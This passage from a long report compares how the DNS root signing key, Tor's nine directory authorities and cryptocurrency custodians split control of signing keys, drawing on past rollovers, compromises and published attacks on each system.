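If both facilities are inaccessible, or if every HSM has failed and the Recovery Key Share Holders cannot come, staff generate a temporary root key in an HSM somewhere else and publish it. Neither group of volunteers can therefore prevent PTI from having a root key to sign with. However, the temporary key is useful only if resolver operators install it.

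### Seventeen seats have changed hands

Only four of the 21 volunteers who took seats in 2010 are still serving. Ondřej Surý, Jiankang Yao and Bevil Wooding are share holders, and Subramanian Moonesamy is the last of the 14 original Crypto Officers. Most of the turnover is recent, with new people taking 14 seats since the start of 2022.

The seats have no published term limits, and IANA fills each one when it becomes vacant. A few volunteers have stayed only briefly. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's inventors, left after three years, and the second person to succeed him now holds the seat.

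The mix of countries has barely changed. The original 21 custodians came from 18 countries by IANA's codes, compared with 17 today, and the number of Americans has fallen from four to three. Russia had a Crypto Officer until 2023 but has none now, while China has kept the same share holder throughout. IANA's list doesn't include reasons for departures, so the Russian one may not have been political. But a treaty between governments would probably need to specify who fills an empty seat, because a state that loses its only custodian will want to know whether it gets another.

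### A root key abandoned with its hardware

On 27 April 2023, ICANN generated a successor to the root key then in use, but never signed anything with it. Wessels and Arends explain that the HSMs had reached the end of their support that year, and that the new key would have outlasted the supported life of the devices that held it. ICANN abandoned the key, bought HSMs from a different vendor and generated another key, KSK-2024, on 26 April 2024.

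The setback caused a delay of almost exactly a year. It was a mild common-cause failure. The second site and the 21 volunteers from many countries did not help, because they all depended on hardware that was going out of support. ICANN saw this problem coming, but a security flaw in the same devices might have exposed the key before anyone knew about it.

This and the pandemic disrupted the schedule. ICANN had planned to replace the root key every three years after the first replacement in 2018, but the key that took over that year stayed in use for eight years.

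### Replacing the root key

Replacing a root key demands more of resolver operators than of custodians, because every resolver that checks signatures has to trust the new key before the old one stops signing. Many resolvers update their trusted keys automatically under the RFC 5011 standard. A resolver detects the new key in the root zone, signed by the old one, and trusts it if it is still there 30 days later. Other resolvers need a software update or someone to edit a file.

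| | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|
| New key generated | 27 October 2016 | 26 April 2024 |
| New key starts signing | 11 October 2018, a year late | 11 October 2026 |
| Time the old key had been signing | 8 years 3 months | 8 years |
| Old key revoked | 11 January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |
| Old key removed from the root zone | 22 March 2019 | Due 22 March 2027 |

ICANN scheduled the first replacement of the root key for October 2017. A month before, about 12,000 internet addresses had reported which root keys they trusted, using a new feature in resolver software. About 5% trusted only the old key and would have stopped working (DNS-OARC's *Root KSK roll delayed* (2017)). ICANN postponed the change. The data were poor, however. Wessels and Arends recall that some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used, and that the keys others reported seemed to change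 from one report to the next.

ICANN's advisers and directors still disagreed after a year of research. ICANN estimated that 0.05% of users, or about two million people, might have problems, well under its limit of 0.5%. It could find good contact details for only about a quarter of the resolver addresses it knew to be at risk. Murphy reported that five of the 22 members of ICANN's security advisory committee wanted more delay, including Verisign's chief security officer and an engineer from Google. One ICANN director voted against going ahead and another apparently abstained.

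David Conrad, then ICANN's chief technology officer, wanted to change the old key so that engineers would stop treating it as permanent and building it into products. Nobody thought the key was in danger, but his reason was a good one, because engineers might otherwise discover only in an emergency that a key cannot be replaced.

ICANN heard of only a few problems after the change, and operators fixed them quickly. *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) showed that the old signatures faded out over two days, because resolvers may keep the root's key set for 48 hours. Before the change, Verisign's root servers received about 15 million requests a day for the root's keys. The number rose to 75 million almost overnight, then climbed to 1.15 billion after ICANN marked the old key as revoked in January 2019. It began to fall only when ICANN removed the old key in March. Some resolvers were apparently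 reacting badly to a revoked key, which nobody had predicted.

Preparations for the second replacement were calmer. ICANN put KSK-2024 into the root zone in January 2025, and about 500 days later more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports trusted it. These resolvers are only a sample, though, and two days before the replacement Huston (2026) was still asking in *Rolling the root key* how many validating resolvers had learned the new key.

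On 15 October 2026, four days after the key change, ICANN announced that it had gone to plan and said it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to the Japanese domain registry JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports isolated complaints. An administrator said older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left email stuck, and the owner of an ASUS router said its firmware had only the old key.

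In November 2026, APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, presented measurements showing that the share of users whose resolvers check DNSSEC signatures had stayed at about 39–40% through the key change. Before the change, about 2% of 13,700 networks (roughly 270) had signalled that they did not trust the new key. Either many of those signals were wrong or the networks were too small to affect the total. APNIC also identified a Bulgarian provider that stopped validating. When a provider does this, its customers can still reach signed sites but lose protection against forged answers, and most would never notice.

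An emergency replacement would be much harder. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) assumes that if PTI discovers at a ceremony that the key is gone, Verisign will have signatures for at least 33 more days. PTI has 48 hours to publish a new key and must give operators at least 30 days' notice, which leaves one day to spare. The lost key could not sign its successor, so the automatic method would not work. Operators would have to install the new key by hand, with as little as 30 days to do it, compared with the 21 months they had in the planned replacement of 2026.

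### Sixteen audits without an exception

IANA (2026) announced that the audit for the year to 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions in the management of the root KSK. Auditors found no exceptions even in 2020, when a locksmith drilled out a safe and employees stood in for the volunteers. ICANN had revised its rules before the pandemic ceremony, which an auditor supervised.

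Audits like these are good evidence that staff follow procedures, keep records and account for their equipment. They are weaker evidence that the procedures are sound, because the operator writes them. They also cannot prove that nobody has a copy of the key, because if someone extracted it through an unknown flaw in an HSM, the logs and seals might show no sign of it. Sixteen ordinary years also cannot show how PTI would respond to a secret government order.

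### A new algorithm

ICANN wants the next replacement to change the type of key as well, from RSA, a signature method from the 1970s, to ECDSA, a newer method with much smaller signatures. It received 12 comments on the plan, ranging from broad support to technical concerns (ICANN, *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover*, 2026). According to Domain Brief, ICANN intends to go ahead with the plan unchanged, generating the ECDSA key in 2027 and retiring the RSA key in 2029.

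On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. Nothing in the statement indicates that the root key is affected, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the kind of key that the root uses. ICANN's plan predates the statement by ten months, so the plan is not a response to it.

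Custodians cannot protect a key from a broken algorithm, since an attacker who could calculate the private key from the public one would not need the custodians' cards or shares. IANA's emergency plan covers this case, and under its recovery procedure, staff choose an algorithm before they generate a replacement key. The two companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, and they are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. ECDSA is not one of those standards, so ICANN would have to change the root's algorithm again to get the same protection.

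## Tor: nine servers that vote, each with its own key

ICANN has many people guard a single key. Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, instead relies on nine servers in six countries, each with its own complete signing key. Tor's software accepts a list of the network's members only when a majority of the nine have signed it.

Tor sends traffic through three volunteer-run servers, called relays, chosen by the user's software (the client). The operator of the first relay, called the guard, can see the user's address but not the destination. The reverse is true for the operator of the last relay, called the exit. Someone who runs both can often work out who is visiting what by matching the timing and volume of traffic at the two ends.

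The client therefore needs a list of relays that nobody has rigged. In the original onion routing network, relays sent their neighbours information about other relays. *The fifteen year struggle of decentralizing privacy-enhancing technology* (2014) explains that an attacker could limit which relays a client knew about and force its connections through hostile ones. Tor introduced directory servers instead, but at first each client trusted whichever server it contacted. *De-anonymisation attacks on Tor* (2020) says that an attacker who compromised one server could attack everyone who used it, and that differences between servers' lists could divide users into groups that an attacker could tell apart. For example, if only one user knows about a relay, traffic through it identifies that user.

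The developers then had the servers vote. Tor calls these servers directory authorities and their joint list of relays the consensus. A false consensus could send every user who accepted it through an attacker's relays. This would remove the anonymity that is the main reason for using Tor, though it would not decrypt HTTPS connections to websites.

### One vote, step by step

The authorities vote every hour, in a sequence laid down in the Tor Project's *Tor specifications*. (The Tor Project is the American non-profit that develops the software.) With the usual five minutes for votes and five for signatures, they produce the noon consensus like this:

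1. At 11:50, each authority sends the others its vote, a signed file that lists every relay it knows and gives each one labels called flags, such as Running, Stable or Exit.
2. At 11:52:30, each authority asks the others for any votes it lacks, and stops accepting late uploads.
3. At 11:55, each authority works out the consensus from the votes, signs it and sends its signature to the others.
4. At 11:57:30, each authority asks for any signatures it lacks.
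5. At noon, the authorities publish the consensus with all the signatures they have collected. Relays copy it and pass it on to clients.

The ban on late uploads, which teor (2020) spelled out more precisely in *dir-spec*, prevents accidental splits. Without it, an authority short of bandwidth might get its vote to only some of the others before the deadline for counting, and those that received the vote would then compute a different list from those that didn't.

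The authorities exchange signatures rather than whole lists because, in the Tor Project's original design, they should all have computed the same list already. Even a one-character difference would mean the lists didn't match, so the Tor Project's *Vote and consensus status document formats* specifies the layout exactly, including which character counts as a space.

The authorities test relays separately and often disagree. A relay gets into the consensus if more than half of all the authorities list it. According to the Tor Project's *Consensus Health* (2026), on 13 November 2026 moria1 counted 8,920 running relays and dannenberg counted 9,483. The consensus had 9,420, which was higher than the counts from six of the eight authorities that voted that day, because different authorities fail to reach different relays.

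Flags need fewer votes. The Tor Project's *Computing a consensus from a set of votes* defines a majority as more than half, usually of the votes cast, and only the authorities that vote on a flag count toward its majority. The BadExit flag marks relays that clients should not use to leave the network. Five authorities were voting on it on 13 November, so three could impose it. If those three conspired, they could flag every honest exit, and the other authorities' software would sign the result because it followed from the votes. Everyone could see which authorities had done it, but only after clients had begun using the list.

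Finally, the client checks the signatures and rejects a consensus unless more than half of the authorities it knows have signed it. It knows them from a file in Tor's source code that lists each authority's name, address and identity key fingerprint. Together these keys are Tor's trust root. When the operator of moria1 changed its keys, the Tor Project had to edit this file and publish new software.

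*Towards an Autonomous System Monitor for Mitigating Correlation Attacks* (2016) notes that a consensus is valid for three hours. The network can therefore miss two votes in a row without the consensus expiring. Ordinary clients keep using an expired consensus for about another day. The DNS root usually has weeks or months of slack.

### Identity keys and signing keys

Each authority has an identity key, meant to last for years, and a signing key that it uses every hour. Operators are supposed to keep the identity key offline. Following the Tor Project's instructions, they use it to sign a certificate for the signing key, then copy only the certificate and the signing key to the server. Each operator does this alone, without the witnesses and shared hardware of a DNSSEC ceremony.

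A thief who copies an authority's signing key can vote as that authority until the key's certificate expires. On 13 November 2026, the authorities' certificates had between 25 days and ten months left. If the thief gets the identity key, they can make new certificates, and the only remedy is to remove that identity from everyone's software.

### Nine authorities in six countries

nothingtohide.nl's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* (2026) gave the location of each authority on 17 October 2026:

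| Authority | Network that hosts it | Country |
|---|---|---|
| bastet | Riseup Networks | United States |
| faravahar | Hurricane Electric | United States |
| moria1 | MIT | United States |
| dannenberg | Chaos Computer Club | Germany |
| gabelmoo | German research network | Germany |
| dizum | Sabotage LLC | Netherlands |
| longclaw | Koumbit | Canada |
| maatuska | A Swedish association | Sweden |
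| tor26 | conova | Austria |

A tenth server, Serge, keeps track of bridges, which are relays that Tor leaves off the public list. It has no vote on the consensus.

With a 5-of-9 quorum, five authorities are needed either to sign a valid list or to prevent one. No single government can reach more than three. The United States and Germany are the only pair of countries that can reach five, and five of the authorities are in EU states.

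Nine authorities were still voting on 4 November 2026, according to 1AEO's *View Relay "bastet"* (2026). By the vote for 02:00 UTC on 13 November, only eight were voting, without bastet. That evening the Tor Project released a version of its software without bastet's keys. The release notes in *tor daemon Changelog* (2026) cite a "potential compromise" and leave open bastet's return with new keys. Tor Browser, which most people use to reach the network, began including the change on 24 November.

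More than half of eight is still five, so removing bastet left the number needed to sign unchanged. But it now takes only four authorities to block:

| Server locations | Of nine, in October | Of eight, without bastet |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3: can do neither | 2: can do neither |
| United States and Canada | 4: can do neither | 3: can do neither |
| United States and Germany | 5: can sign or block | 4: can only block |
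| Germany, Netherlands, Sweden and Austria | 5: can sign or block | 5: can sign or block |

Certificate expiry dates put a time limit on some of these coalitions. If police in the four EU states had seized the five servers there on 13 November and copied the signing keys, but had not found the identity keys, they could have signed false lists for 25 days. Maatuska's certificate was due to expire on 8 December, which would have left them with four valid signing keys, one short of a majority.

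These counts are based on where the servers are, but the operators may live elsewhere. For years longclaw, which is in Canada, listed its contact as Riseup, an American collective whose network also hosts bastet. If longclaw's operator lives in the United States, American authorities could pressure the people behind four of the nine servers in the October count, one short of a quorum. A server can also be harder to exploit if its operator lives abroad, because police who seize the server will not find the identity key on it.

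The Tor Project publishes the software that tells clients which authorities to trust, a power that the table leaves out. A government that could force it to ship a false list would not need to control any of the nine real authorities. Someone would probably notice, because the source code is public and outsiders can rebuild Tor Browser from it to check that the released version matches. But the Tor Project is subject to American law, as ICANN is, however widely the servers are spread.

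In the October data, the records for gabelmoo and longclaw begin in mid-July 2026, although both servers are many years old. These records follow a server's relay identity, which is separate from the identity it votes with. A new voting identity would have made clients ignore the authority's signature until they updated, and *tor daemon Changelog* lists no such change for either server between June and November. The voting keys therefore probably stayed the same, but the reason for the new relay identities is unclear.

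### Weak, exposed and stolen keys

Tor's authorities can fail in three ways. Someone else can obtain their keys (a failure of secrecy), they can sign a list they should not have signed (correctness), or they can fail to produce a list (availability). Secrecy has failed, or may have failed, at least six times since 2008.

The earliest case came closest to giving an attacker a quorum. In May 2008 developers learned that a flaw in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had made the cryptographic keys it generated easy to guess. At least three of the six authorities had weak identity keys, which Dingledine (2008), in *Tor security advisory*, called "uncomfortably close" to a majority. An attacker who guessed those three keys would have needed one more for a majority. For about six weeks the authorities signed with both old and new keys so that people who had not updated could still connect.

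The operators shared the flaw because they had chosen the same operating system. They had not conspired, and nobody had broken into their servers. On the day the flaw became public, Mathewson (2008) wrote in *Mass authority migration with legacy keys* that dropping one bad authority is easy, but a serious enough bug in Tor, or in an operating system that most authorities use, could compromise more than half of them at once. He proposed a way to replace most of the keys together without immediately cutting off older clients.

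In January 2010 the Tor developers found that intruders had broken into moria1 and gabelmoo, two of the seven authorities at the time, and into a server for network statistics. A majority required four signatures, so the intruders would have been two signatures short even if they had copied the keys. According to *tor infrastructure compromised upgrade now* (2010), a blogger's account of the developers' announcement, the intruders seemed to want bandwidth and took little interest in the machines' contents. The operators rebuilt the servers and made new keys. Users still had to update their clients, and OSV's *CVE-2010-0383* (2010) lists the older versions as vulnerable because they still trusted the old identity keys.

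The machine that ran moria1 also held Tor's source code, and in the break-in the risk to that code was more serious than the risk to the vote. Someone who altered the code unnoticed could have replaced the entire list of authorities in the next release. The developers audited the code and found no malicious changes, though secrets on the machine may have been exposed.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, became public in April 2014. It let strangers read parts of a server's memory, where a signing key might be. Identity keys kept offline were safe, so operators could issue certificates for new signing keys. But the old certificates had not expired, so anyone who had stolen an old signing key could still have used it. Mathewson (2014), in *Implications of openssl bug on directory authorities*, suggested building a blacklist of the old signing keys into the software and designing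 a better way to revoke keys "for the next time". A Tor release in May 2014 included the blacklist. Heartbleed is the one incident in which separating identity keys from signing keys clearly helped.

Separating the keys helped less in 2022, when Roger Dingledine replaced both the identity key and the signing key of moria1, the server he runs, after a suspected automated attack. The note on the source code change called this good practice after more than a decade. Dingledine was franker in a later message to relay operators, *upcoming directory authority changes*, where he wrote that he had no evidence that anyone had misused the keys and was changing them "to be extra safe". In a passage quoted in a reply to the message, he also admitted that the separation of keys never quite seems to match the security problems that arise in practice, though it certainly adds complexity.

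The same message covered faravahar, which the Tor Project had removed from its software in November 2022. Its host had been Team Cymru, an American security company that sells data on internet traffic and whose customers included the US military. Again there was no evidence of misuse, but a host with physical access to a server may be able to copy its signing key. faravahar's present record starts in August 2023 at another American company, so different people have physical access to the server, but it is still within reach of the US government.

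While faravahar was away, a valid consensus needed five signatures out of eight, and the same has been true since bastet was removed. Dingledine argued that users would have been safe even if he had underestimated what happened to both servers. His argument holds if the vote works as intended, because two keys are three short of the five needed.

### When one authority is enough

Luo, Bhat and colleagues (2024) found in *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol* that a single dishonest authority could produce a second valid consensus containing malicious relays and show it only to chosen victims.

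The weakness is that an authority can send different votes to different authorities. Suppose one of the nine sends one version to four of the others and a different version to the remaining four. If the honest votes are split so evenly that the ninth decides the outcome, the two groups compute different lists. The four honest authorities in each group sign the list they computed, and the dishonest one signs both, so each list has five signatures.

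The victim's client would find nothing wrong with the signatures on the false list. Other people would see only the public list, which would have five signatures instead of the usual nine. That might not raise alarm, because authorities also split by accident. An explanation of one such split in *Invalid consensus today*, a 2016 mailing-list thread, said that this "usually causes no great concern". Luo and colleagues concluded that even a complete archive of published lists could not prove that nobody had ever fallen victim. This is a serious qualification to Tor's record, because the absence of known false lists is weak evidence that no single user ever received one.

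The researchers built a monitor that clients could consult before accepting a list. They also designed a replacement for the vote exchange, in which the authorities agree on what each of them sent before counting the votes. The replacement takes five rounds of messages when all goes well and nine at most.

Tor's developers fixed a related but smaller flaw in September 2026. Once a day the authorities jointly produce a random number, which determines where in the network clients look for onion services (sites reachable only through Tor). Each authority first commits to a secret value by publishing a kind of fingerprint of it, then reveals the value, so nobody can choose a value after seeing everyone else's. The flaw let a dishonest authority copy another's commitment and later its revealed value. The honest authorities might then disagree about the result, according to the release notes published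 by Openwall (2026), a computer security site. The bug, which dated from 2016, let an attacker disrupt the agreement, which is less serious than choosing its outcome.

A list can also be correct and still lead users to hostile relays. In August 2026 attackers broke into servers that ran 333 of Tor's roughly 3,000 exit relays. KABA's *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (2026) describes how, on 2 October, they began intercepting remote logins that passed through these relays. Cimpanu's *Hacker hijacks 10% of Tor exit nodes* (2026) reports that they also collected unencrypted email. The relays were on the list because they were real and passed the authorities' tests. KABA noticed the interception on the first morning because his computer warned him that a server's key had changed.

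Two days later the authorities gave the relays the BadExit flag. When the attackers restarted many of them on 5 October, clients would use them only as middle relays. Nobody had attacked the authorities' keys, and voting spread the decision quickly, but the vote was not how the problem was found. Luo and colleagues make the same point about relay lists in general, which Tor relies on outside audits to police.

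### When no valid list arrives

On 19 December 2014 the Tor Project warned, without naming a source, that someone might try to disable the network within days by seizing directory authorities. The warning was about availability, but seizing authorities would also have exposed their signing keys. Two days later a volunteer reported losing control of several servers in a Dutch data centre, but these were exits and other services without a vote. No authority was seized, so the episode doesn't show how well Tor would survive losing five of them. New authorities and a new software release could restore the network, but users would first have to install the update.

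Overload has harmed Tor more than the police have. In August 2013 a botnet brought the number of daily users to about six million, and relays had to send up to 18 terabytes a day to answer requests for directory information. Tor slowed but kept working. In January 2021 a flood of requests overwhelmed the authorities themselves, and for several hours they could not produce a consensus. Many onion services became unreachable, even though the relays were still running, because the services' software required an unexpired consensus. Developers soon changed the software to accept one that had recently expired. This made it harder to take services offline by overloading the authorities, but it also let an old consensus circulate for longer.

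In a milder case that November, an automatic alert in the Tor Project's *Consensus issues* (2021) reported that faravahar and longclaw were serving lists more than an hour old and that their signatures were missing from the new one. The other seven servers had signed, two more than necessary.

*Five Minutes of DDoS Brings Down Tor*, a 2025 paper by Luo, Kate and two other researchers, showed in a controlled test that flooding a majority of the authorities for five minutes could make a vote fail. The researchers put the cost of doing so every hour at $53.28 a month, or about seven cents a vote. The relevant obstacle to stopping Tor may therefore be bandwidth and not the laws of six countries. The current protocol assumes that messages arrive on time. The researchers proposed a replacement that can tolerate long delays of unknown length, and their prototype ran about as fast as the existing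 system.

Key changes have also caused problems, because each client checks signatures against its own copy of the authorities' keys. In March 2016 a split vote produced a consensus with exactly five signatures, one of them from dannenberg, which had recently changed its key. Clients without the new key counted only four valid signatures and rejected the consensus. In December 2022 some relays still accepted faravahar's signature while newer clients did not, so relays passed on consensuses that those clients rejected. The Tor Project's *\[warn\] Received http status code 404* records the resulting warnings and describes them as harmless as long as they don't persist. Even when a quorum of custodians agrees, the software of some people who rely on it can reject the result.

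Even when all nine authorities are honest and available, they can cut people off by following the same bad instruction. On 28 October 2026, new software made them declare certain features compulsory, partly to save bandwidth. Clients from the 0.4.8 series and earlier shut down. Older clients also mishandled the new format, and large numbers of them contacted the same servers at once. A week later, an emergency release for the authorities reversed the requirement.

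Another flood was under way by mid-November. Most relay operators had noticed it, and the Tor Project's *Security Release 0.4.9.17* (2026) attributed it to an enormous number of client connections. The flood targeted the relays, and the authorities still produced a list. With bastet gone, though, the vote would have failed if four authorities had not taken part.

### Nine operators and one program

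A fair objection is that Tor's operators are not independent. They belong to a small community of people who know one another, and Tor's developers choose them largely for that reason. They also all run the same program. In October 2026 eight of the nine servers were on three neighbouring releases, and the ninth, moria1, was running a development version to test it. A flaw that has been in the code for years is likely to be on all nine servers.

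Such flaws are becoming easier to find. On 8 September 2026, the Tor Project credited reports from large language models for seven numbered security fixes. Two weeks later, it attributed another ten to the same stream of reports. Most of the flaws affected clients and relays, and the developers reported no attacks that used them. But attackers have access to language models too, and a flaw that let them take over one authority would probably let them take over five.

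Tor's defenders can reply that personal trust has advantages that formal independence lacks. A stranger cannot volunteer to run an authority, so an intelligence service would have to recruit or deceive someone the other operators have known for years. People who know one another can also agree on an emergency change in a day or two, as the operators did with the hijacked exits. The authorities' votes are also public, and automatic alerts name those that disagree, even over a single relay. One alert (Tor Project, 2025) showed that gabelmoo and moria1 had given a relay the BadExit flag, while faravahar and longclaw had not. The volunteers who guard the DNS root's key have no comparable record of how each of them judged a request.

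The reply is convincing about open misconduct, such as an authority that keeps voting for suspicious relays. It is weaker when an authority gives different people different information, as *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol* showed. It does not cover a copied key, because an intruder who takes a signing key and never uses it does not change the votes. Friendship is also little help when a court order forbids the operator to talk about it.

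The record supports the critics' concerns about software and the defenders' trust in the operators. No operator is known to have betrayed the network, but shared software exposed half the authorities' keys in 2008 and put signing keys at risk again in 2014. Both failures came from Debian and OpenSSL, which are not part of Tor, so checking the operators' nationalities and loyalties would not have revealed them.

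Tor is writing a second version of the authority software as part of Arti, its replacement for the original program, according to the Tor Project's *Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8*. Having two programs would still leave the vote exposed to a single flaw. If nine authorities split between two programs, at least five must run the same one, and a flaw in it could compromise a quorum. If eight authorities split evenly, a flaw in one program would affect only four of them, but four failures would be enough to block the vote. To keep any single flaw from allowing a list to be forged or blocked, nine authorities would need at least three independent programs that also didn't share an operating system or an encryption library.

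## Splitting a cryptocurrency signing key across regions

Custodians who sign a bad cryptocurrency payment usually can't undo it, whereas Tor's authorities can replace a bad list an hour later. A cryptocurrency is a ledger that many independent computers keep together. The ledger assigns coins to addresses, and anyone who can sign with an address's private key can spend its coins. The computers check the signature but not who made it or why. No bank can reverse the payment, although the issuers of some tokens can freeze them. Winston & Strawn's *Custody Considerations Part II* compares a crypto asset to a bearer instrument, because whoever holds the private key effectively owns the asset.

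An exchange also needs its key to be usable at any hour, because it may have to pay customers at any time, while PTI needs the root KSK four times a year. Urban (2026), in *Deploying MPC in the Wild*, writes from the perspective of Dfns, a company that sells wallet infrastructure, and describes the conflict this creates between access and security. The owner needs to be able to reach the key, but a thief could use any means of access the owner has. Coinbase, an American exchange, put the assets in its custody at $245.7 billion in its *Interagency Charter and Federal Deposit Insurance Application* (2025), about 7% of the value of all crypto assets at the time.

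### Pieces of a key in separate vaults

The simplest way to divide control is to keep the key offline and in pieces. Staff generate it on a computer with no network connection, split it with Shamir's scheme and lock the shares in vaults in different places. To make a payment, they prepare an unsigned transaction on an ordinary computer and carry it to the offline computer on a drive. Once enough custodians have brought their shares, the offline computer rebuilds the key, signs the transaction and destroys its copy of the key, as Shamir's cheque-signing machine does. Staff then carry the signed transaction back to a connected computer.

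An intruder on the company's network cannot reach the key. But a payment can take hours or days, and putting the vaults on different continents does not protect the key while the whole key is on the signing machine.

### Separate keys and a rule on the ledger

In a multisignature wallet, each custodian generates a complete key and shares only the public half. The wallet's address commits to a rule, for example that a payment needs signatures from any two of three listed keys. Each custodian receives the full transaction, checks it and signs it alone. The wallet software attaches two signatures, and the computers that run the ledger check both against the rule.

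*Evolving Bitcoin Custody*, a 2023 paper, compares multisignature wallets with threshold signatures. Custodians in a multisignature wallet can work at different times, because each only has to receive one message and send one. The ledger also records which keys signed, which the paper says deters misconduct. However, the owner gives up some privacy, because the ledger reveals at least part of the signing rule.

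To replace a custodian, the owner must move the coins to a new address with a new set of keys. Porechna (2026) points out in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* that a stolen key stays dangerous until the owner does so. One advantage of the move is that the old keys are worthless once the old address is empty, which anyone can check on the ledger.

### One key that no machine holds

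With a threshold signature, the ledger shows one ordinary public key and one ordinary signature. The custodians' machines enforce the quorum among themselves, using techniques called multi-party computation (MPC).

Suppose three machines, in Switzerland, Singapore and the United States, will share a 2-of-3 key. They begin by generating the key together, so that no dealer ever sees it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, as in the earlier example of Shamir's scheme. Each machine picks a secret random line and calculates the line's height at x = 1, 2 and 3. It keeps the height at its own position and sends each of the other machines the height at that machine's position.

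| Machine that picks the line | Secret line | Number for Switzerland (x = 1) | Number for Singapore (x = 2) | Number for the US (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3 + 8x | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Singapore | 6 + 2x | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| United States | 9 + 4x | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Sum | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Each machine adds up its column to get its share. The shares and the key, 7, are the same as in the earlier example, but this time nobody has calculated the key. The Swiss machine has only its own line and the 8 and 2 it received, and these fit every possible key equally well. In a real system the numbers are about 77 digits long. The machines also publish values that they use to catch a participant who sends inconsistent numbers and to calculate the public key.

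Signing is harder. Bitcoin and Ethereum use a signature method called ECDSA, in which the main part of the signature is

s = (h + r × d) / k

Here h is the hash of the transaction, d is the private key, k is a random number used only for this signature, and r is a public number derived from k. Anyone who learned k could solve the equation for d. The machines therefore have to split both d and k among themselves, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) identifies multiplying these split secrets as a main difficulty.

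Adding shared numbers is easy because each machine adds its own parts, but multiplication also requires combining parts held by different machines. If one machine holds a₁ and b₁ and another holds a₂ and b₂, the product (a₁ + a₂) × (b₁ + b₂) includes a₁ × b₂ and a₂ × b₁, which neither machine can calculate alone. The machines exchange encrypted messages that leave each with a random-looking number, and these two numbers add up to the sum of the missing terms. Each machine can then produce a partial signature, and the partial signatures combine into s.

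During signing, each machine has access to its own share, the hash, random-looking messages and the finished signature, but not to the other shares or k. It may not receive the payment details either. The hash does not reveal the amount or recipient, so a machine without those details cannot identify a theft and refuse to sign.

Most of the work does not depend on the transaction, so the machines can do it in advance. In Urban's benchmarks, this preparation took about 1.5 seconds per signature with an older protocol, and the final step then took microseconds. The machines must use each prepared value only once, because two signatures with the same k reveal the private key.

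Urban also prefers to route all messages through a central coordinator, so that the machines holding key shares don't have to accept connections from the internet. The machines encrypt their messages to each other, and a hostile coordinator could delay or drop them but not forge a signature. Whoever runs the only coordinator can therefore stop every payment without holding a share, and Urban proposes running several to prevent this.

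The machines can also make a stolen share useless by refreshing their shares without a dealer. Each picks a random line that passes through zero, say with slopes of 1, 6 and 7, and sends out its heights as before. The slopes add up to 14, which is 3 modulo 11, so Switzerland adds 3 to its share, Singapore adds 6 and the United States adds 9. The new shares are 2, 8 and 3, but the key is still 7, so the address stays the same and no coins move.

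The same method can give shares to new custodians and leave out old ones, again without a transaction. But outsiders cannot see the change. If two former custodians kept their old shares, they could still sign, and only moving the coins to a new key would stop them.

### Who decides what to sign

A valid signature proves that enough machines took part, not that the payment made sense. A separate software layer, the policy engine, checks each request against the owner's rules before the machines sign.

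Suppose an employee asks to send 500 bitcoins to another exchange. The engine checks the amount against a limit and the destination against a list of approved addresses. Above a certain sum, it may require several approvers and a delay during which someone can cancel the transfer. Hong Kong's securities regulator requires trading platforms to enforce lists of approved addresses, according to the law firm site Charltons Quantum.

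Such rules must distinguish payments from change. A Bitcoin wallet pays by spending the whole of an earlier receipt and sending the remainder back to itself as change. A rule that counted the change as spending would block small payments, while one that relied on the label in the request would let a thief label a payment to any address as change. 蕃新聞's *Google Cloud推MPC加密貨幣託管服務 銀行搶先試用、2027年初商用* (2026) reports that Google, which is testing a threshold signing service with banks, added rules in October 2026 that assess the amount, identify the type of destination and detect change. Google plans a commercial launch in early 2027.

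The approvers read a description on a screen, such as "500 bitcoins to exchange X", but the machines sign a string of bytes. If someone has tampered with the software that turns the bytes into words, five honest approvers can unknowingly authorise a theft. A separate device that decodes the transaction itself is a better safeguard than additional approvers looking at the same web page.

Control of a split key also depends on who can change the rules for using it. Fireblocks, a large wallet technology company, lets customers run a signing server that holds both a share of the signing key and "configuration keys" for approving changes to the customer's account. Someone who took over that server could take part in approving those changes as well as in signing. Blockdaemon, another supplier, restricts which software can use the shares. Each share is encrypted, and the cloud provider's key service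 releases the decryption key only to an enclave, a protected area of a processor, whose program matches an approved fingerprint. This stops an ordinary administrator from reading the share, but whoever approves the fingerprints can approve a different program.

If all three machines sign whatever one policy engine approves, whoever controls that engine can move the money without holding any key shares. A 2-of-3 quorum protects the money better when each custodian checks the full transaction against its own rules.

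### What custodians disclose about location

Custodians advertise separation in similar words, and their technical documents describe quite different arrangements.

Fireblocks' documents differ on how it distributes key shares. Its developer guide states that it spreads them across several cloud providers to protect against the compromise of one data centre, and its *Flexible deployment models* makes a similar claim. According to its more detailed support documentation, two of the three signing machines run in Fireblocks' own cloud environment and the third belongs to the customer. Microsoft Azure hosts the components that handle key shares, while Amazon's cloud stores no secret key material and Google's serves as a cache. The company's March 2026 list of subcontractors likewise names only Microsoft for managing key shares, in the United States or the EU depending on the client. The claim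 about several clouds can still be true if the customer keeps the third share with another provider, but Fireblocks' own two shares appear to depend on one American provider.

MPCVault's *Architecture* describes a key with one share on the customer's device and the others on Google Cloud and Azure, in enclaves from different chipmakers. A flaw in one kind of chip would expose only one of the cloud shares, although MPCVault runs both enclaves. In Ripple's *Multi-party computation (MPC) overview*, Ripple and the customer run two machines each and any three can sign, so neither side can pay without the other.

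| Service | Quorum | Who runs the shares or keys | Documented location |
|---|---|---|---|
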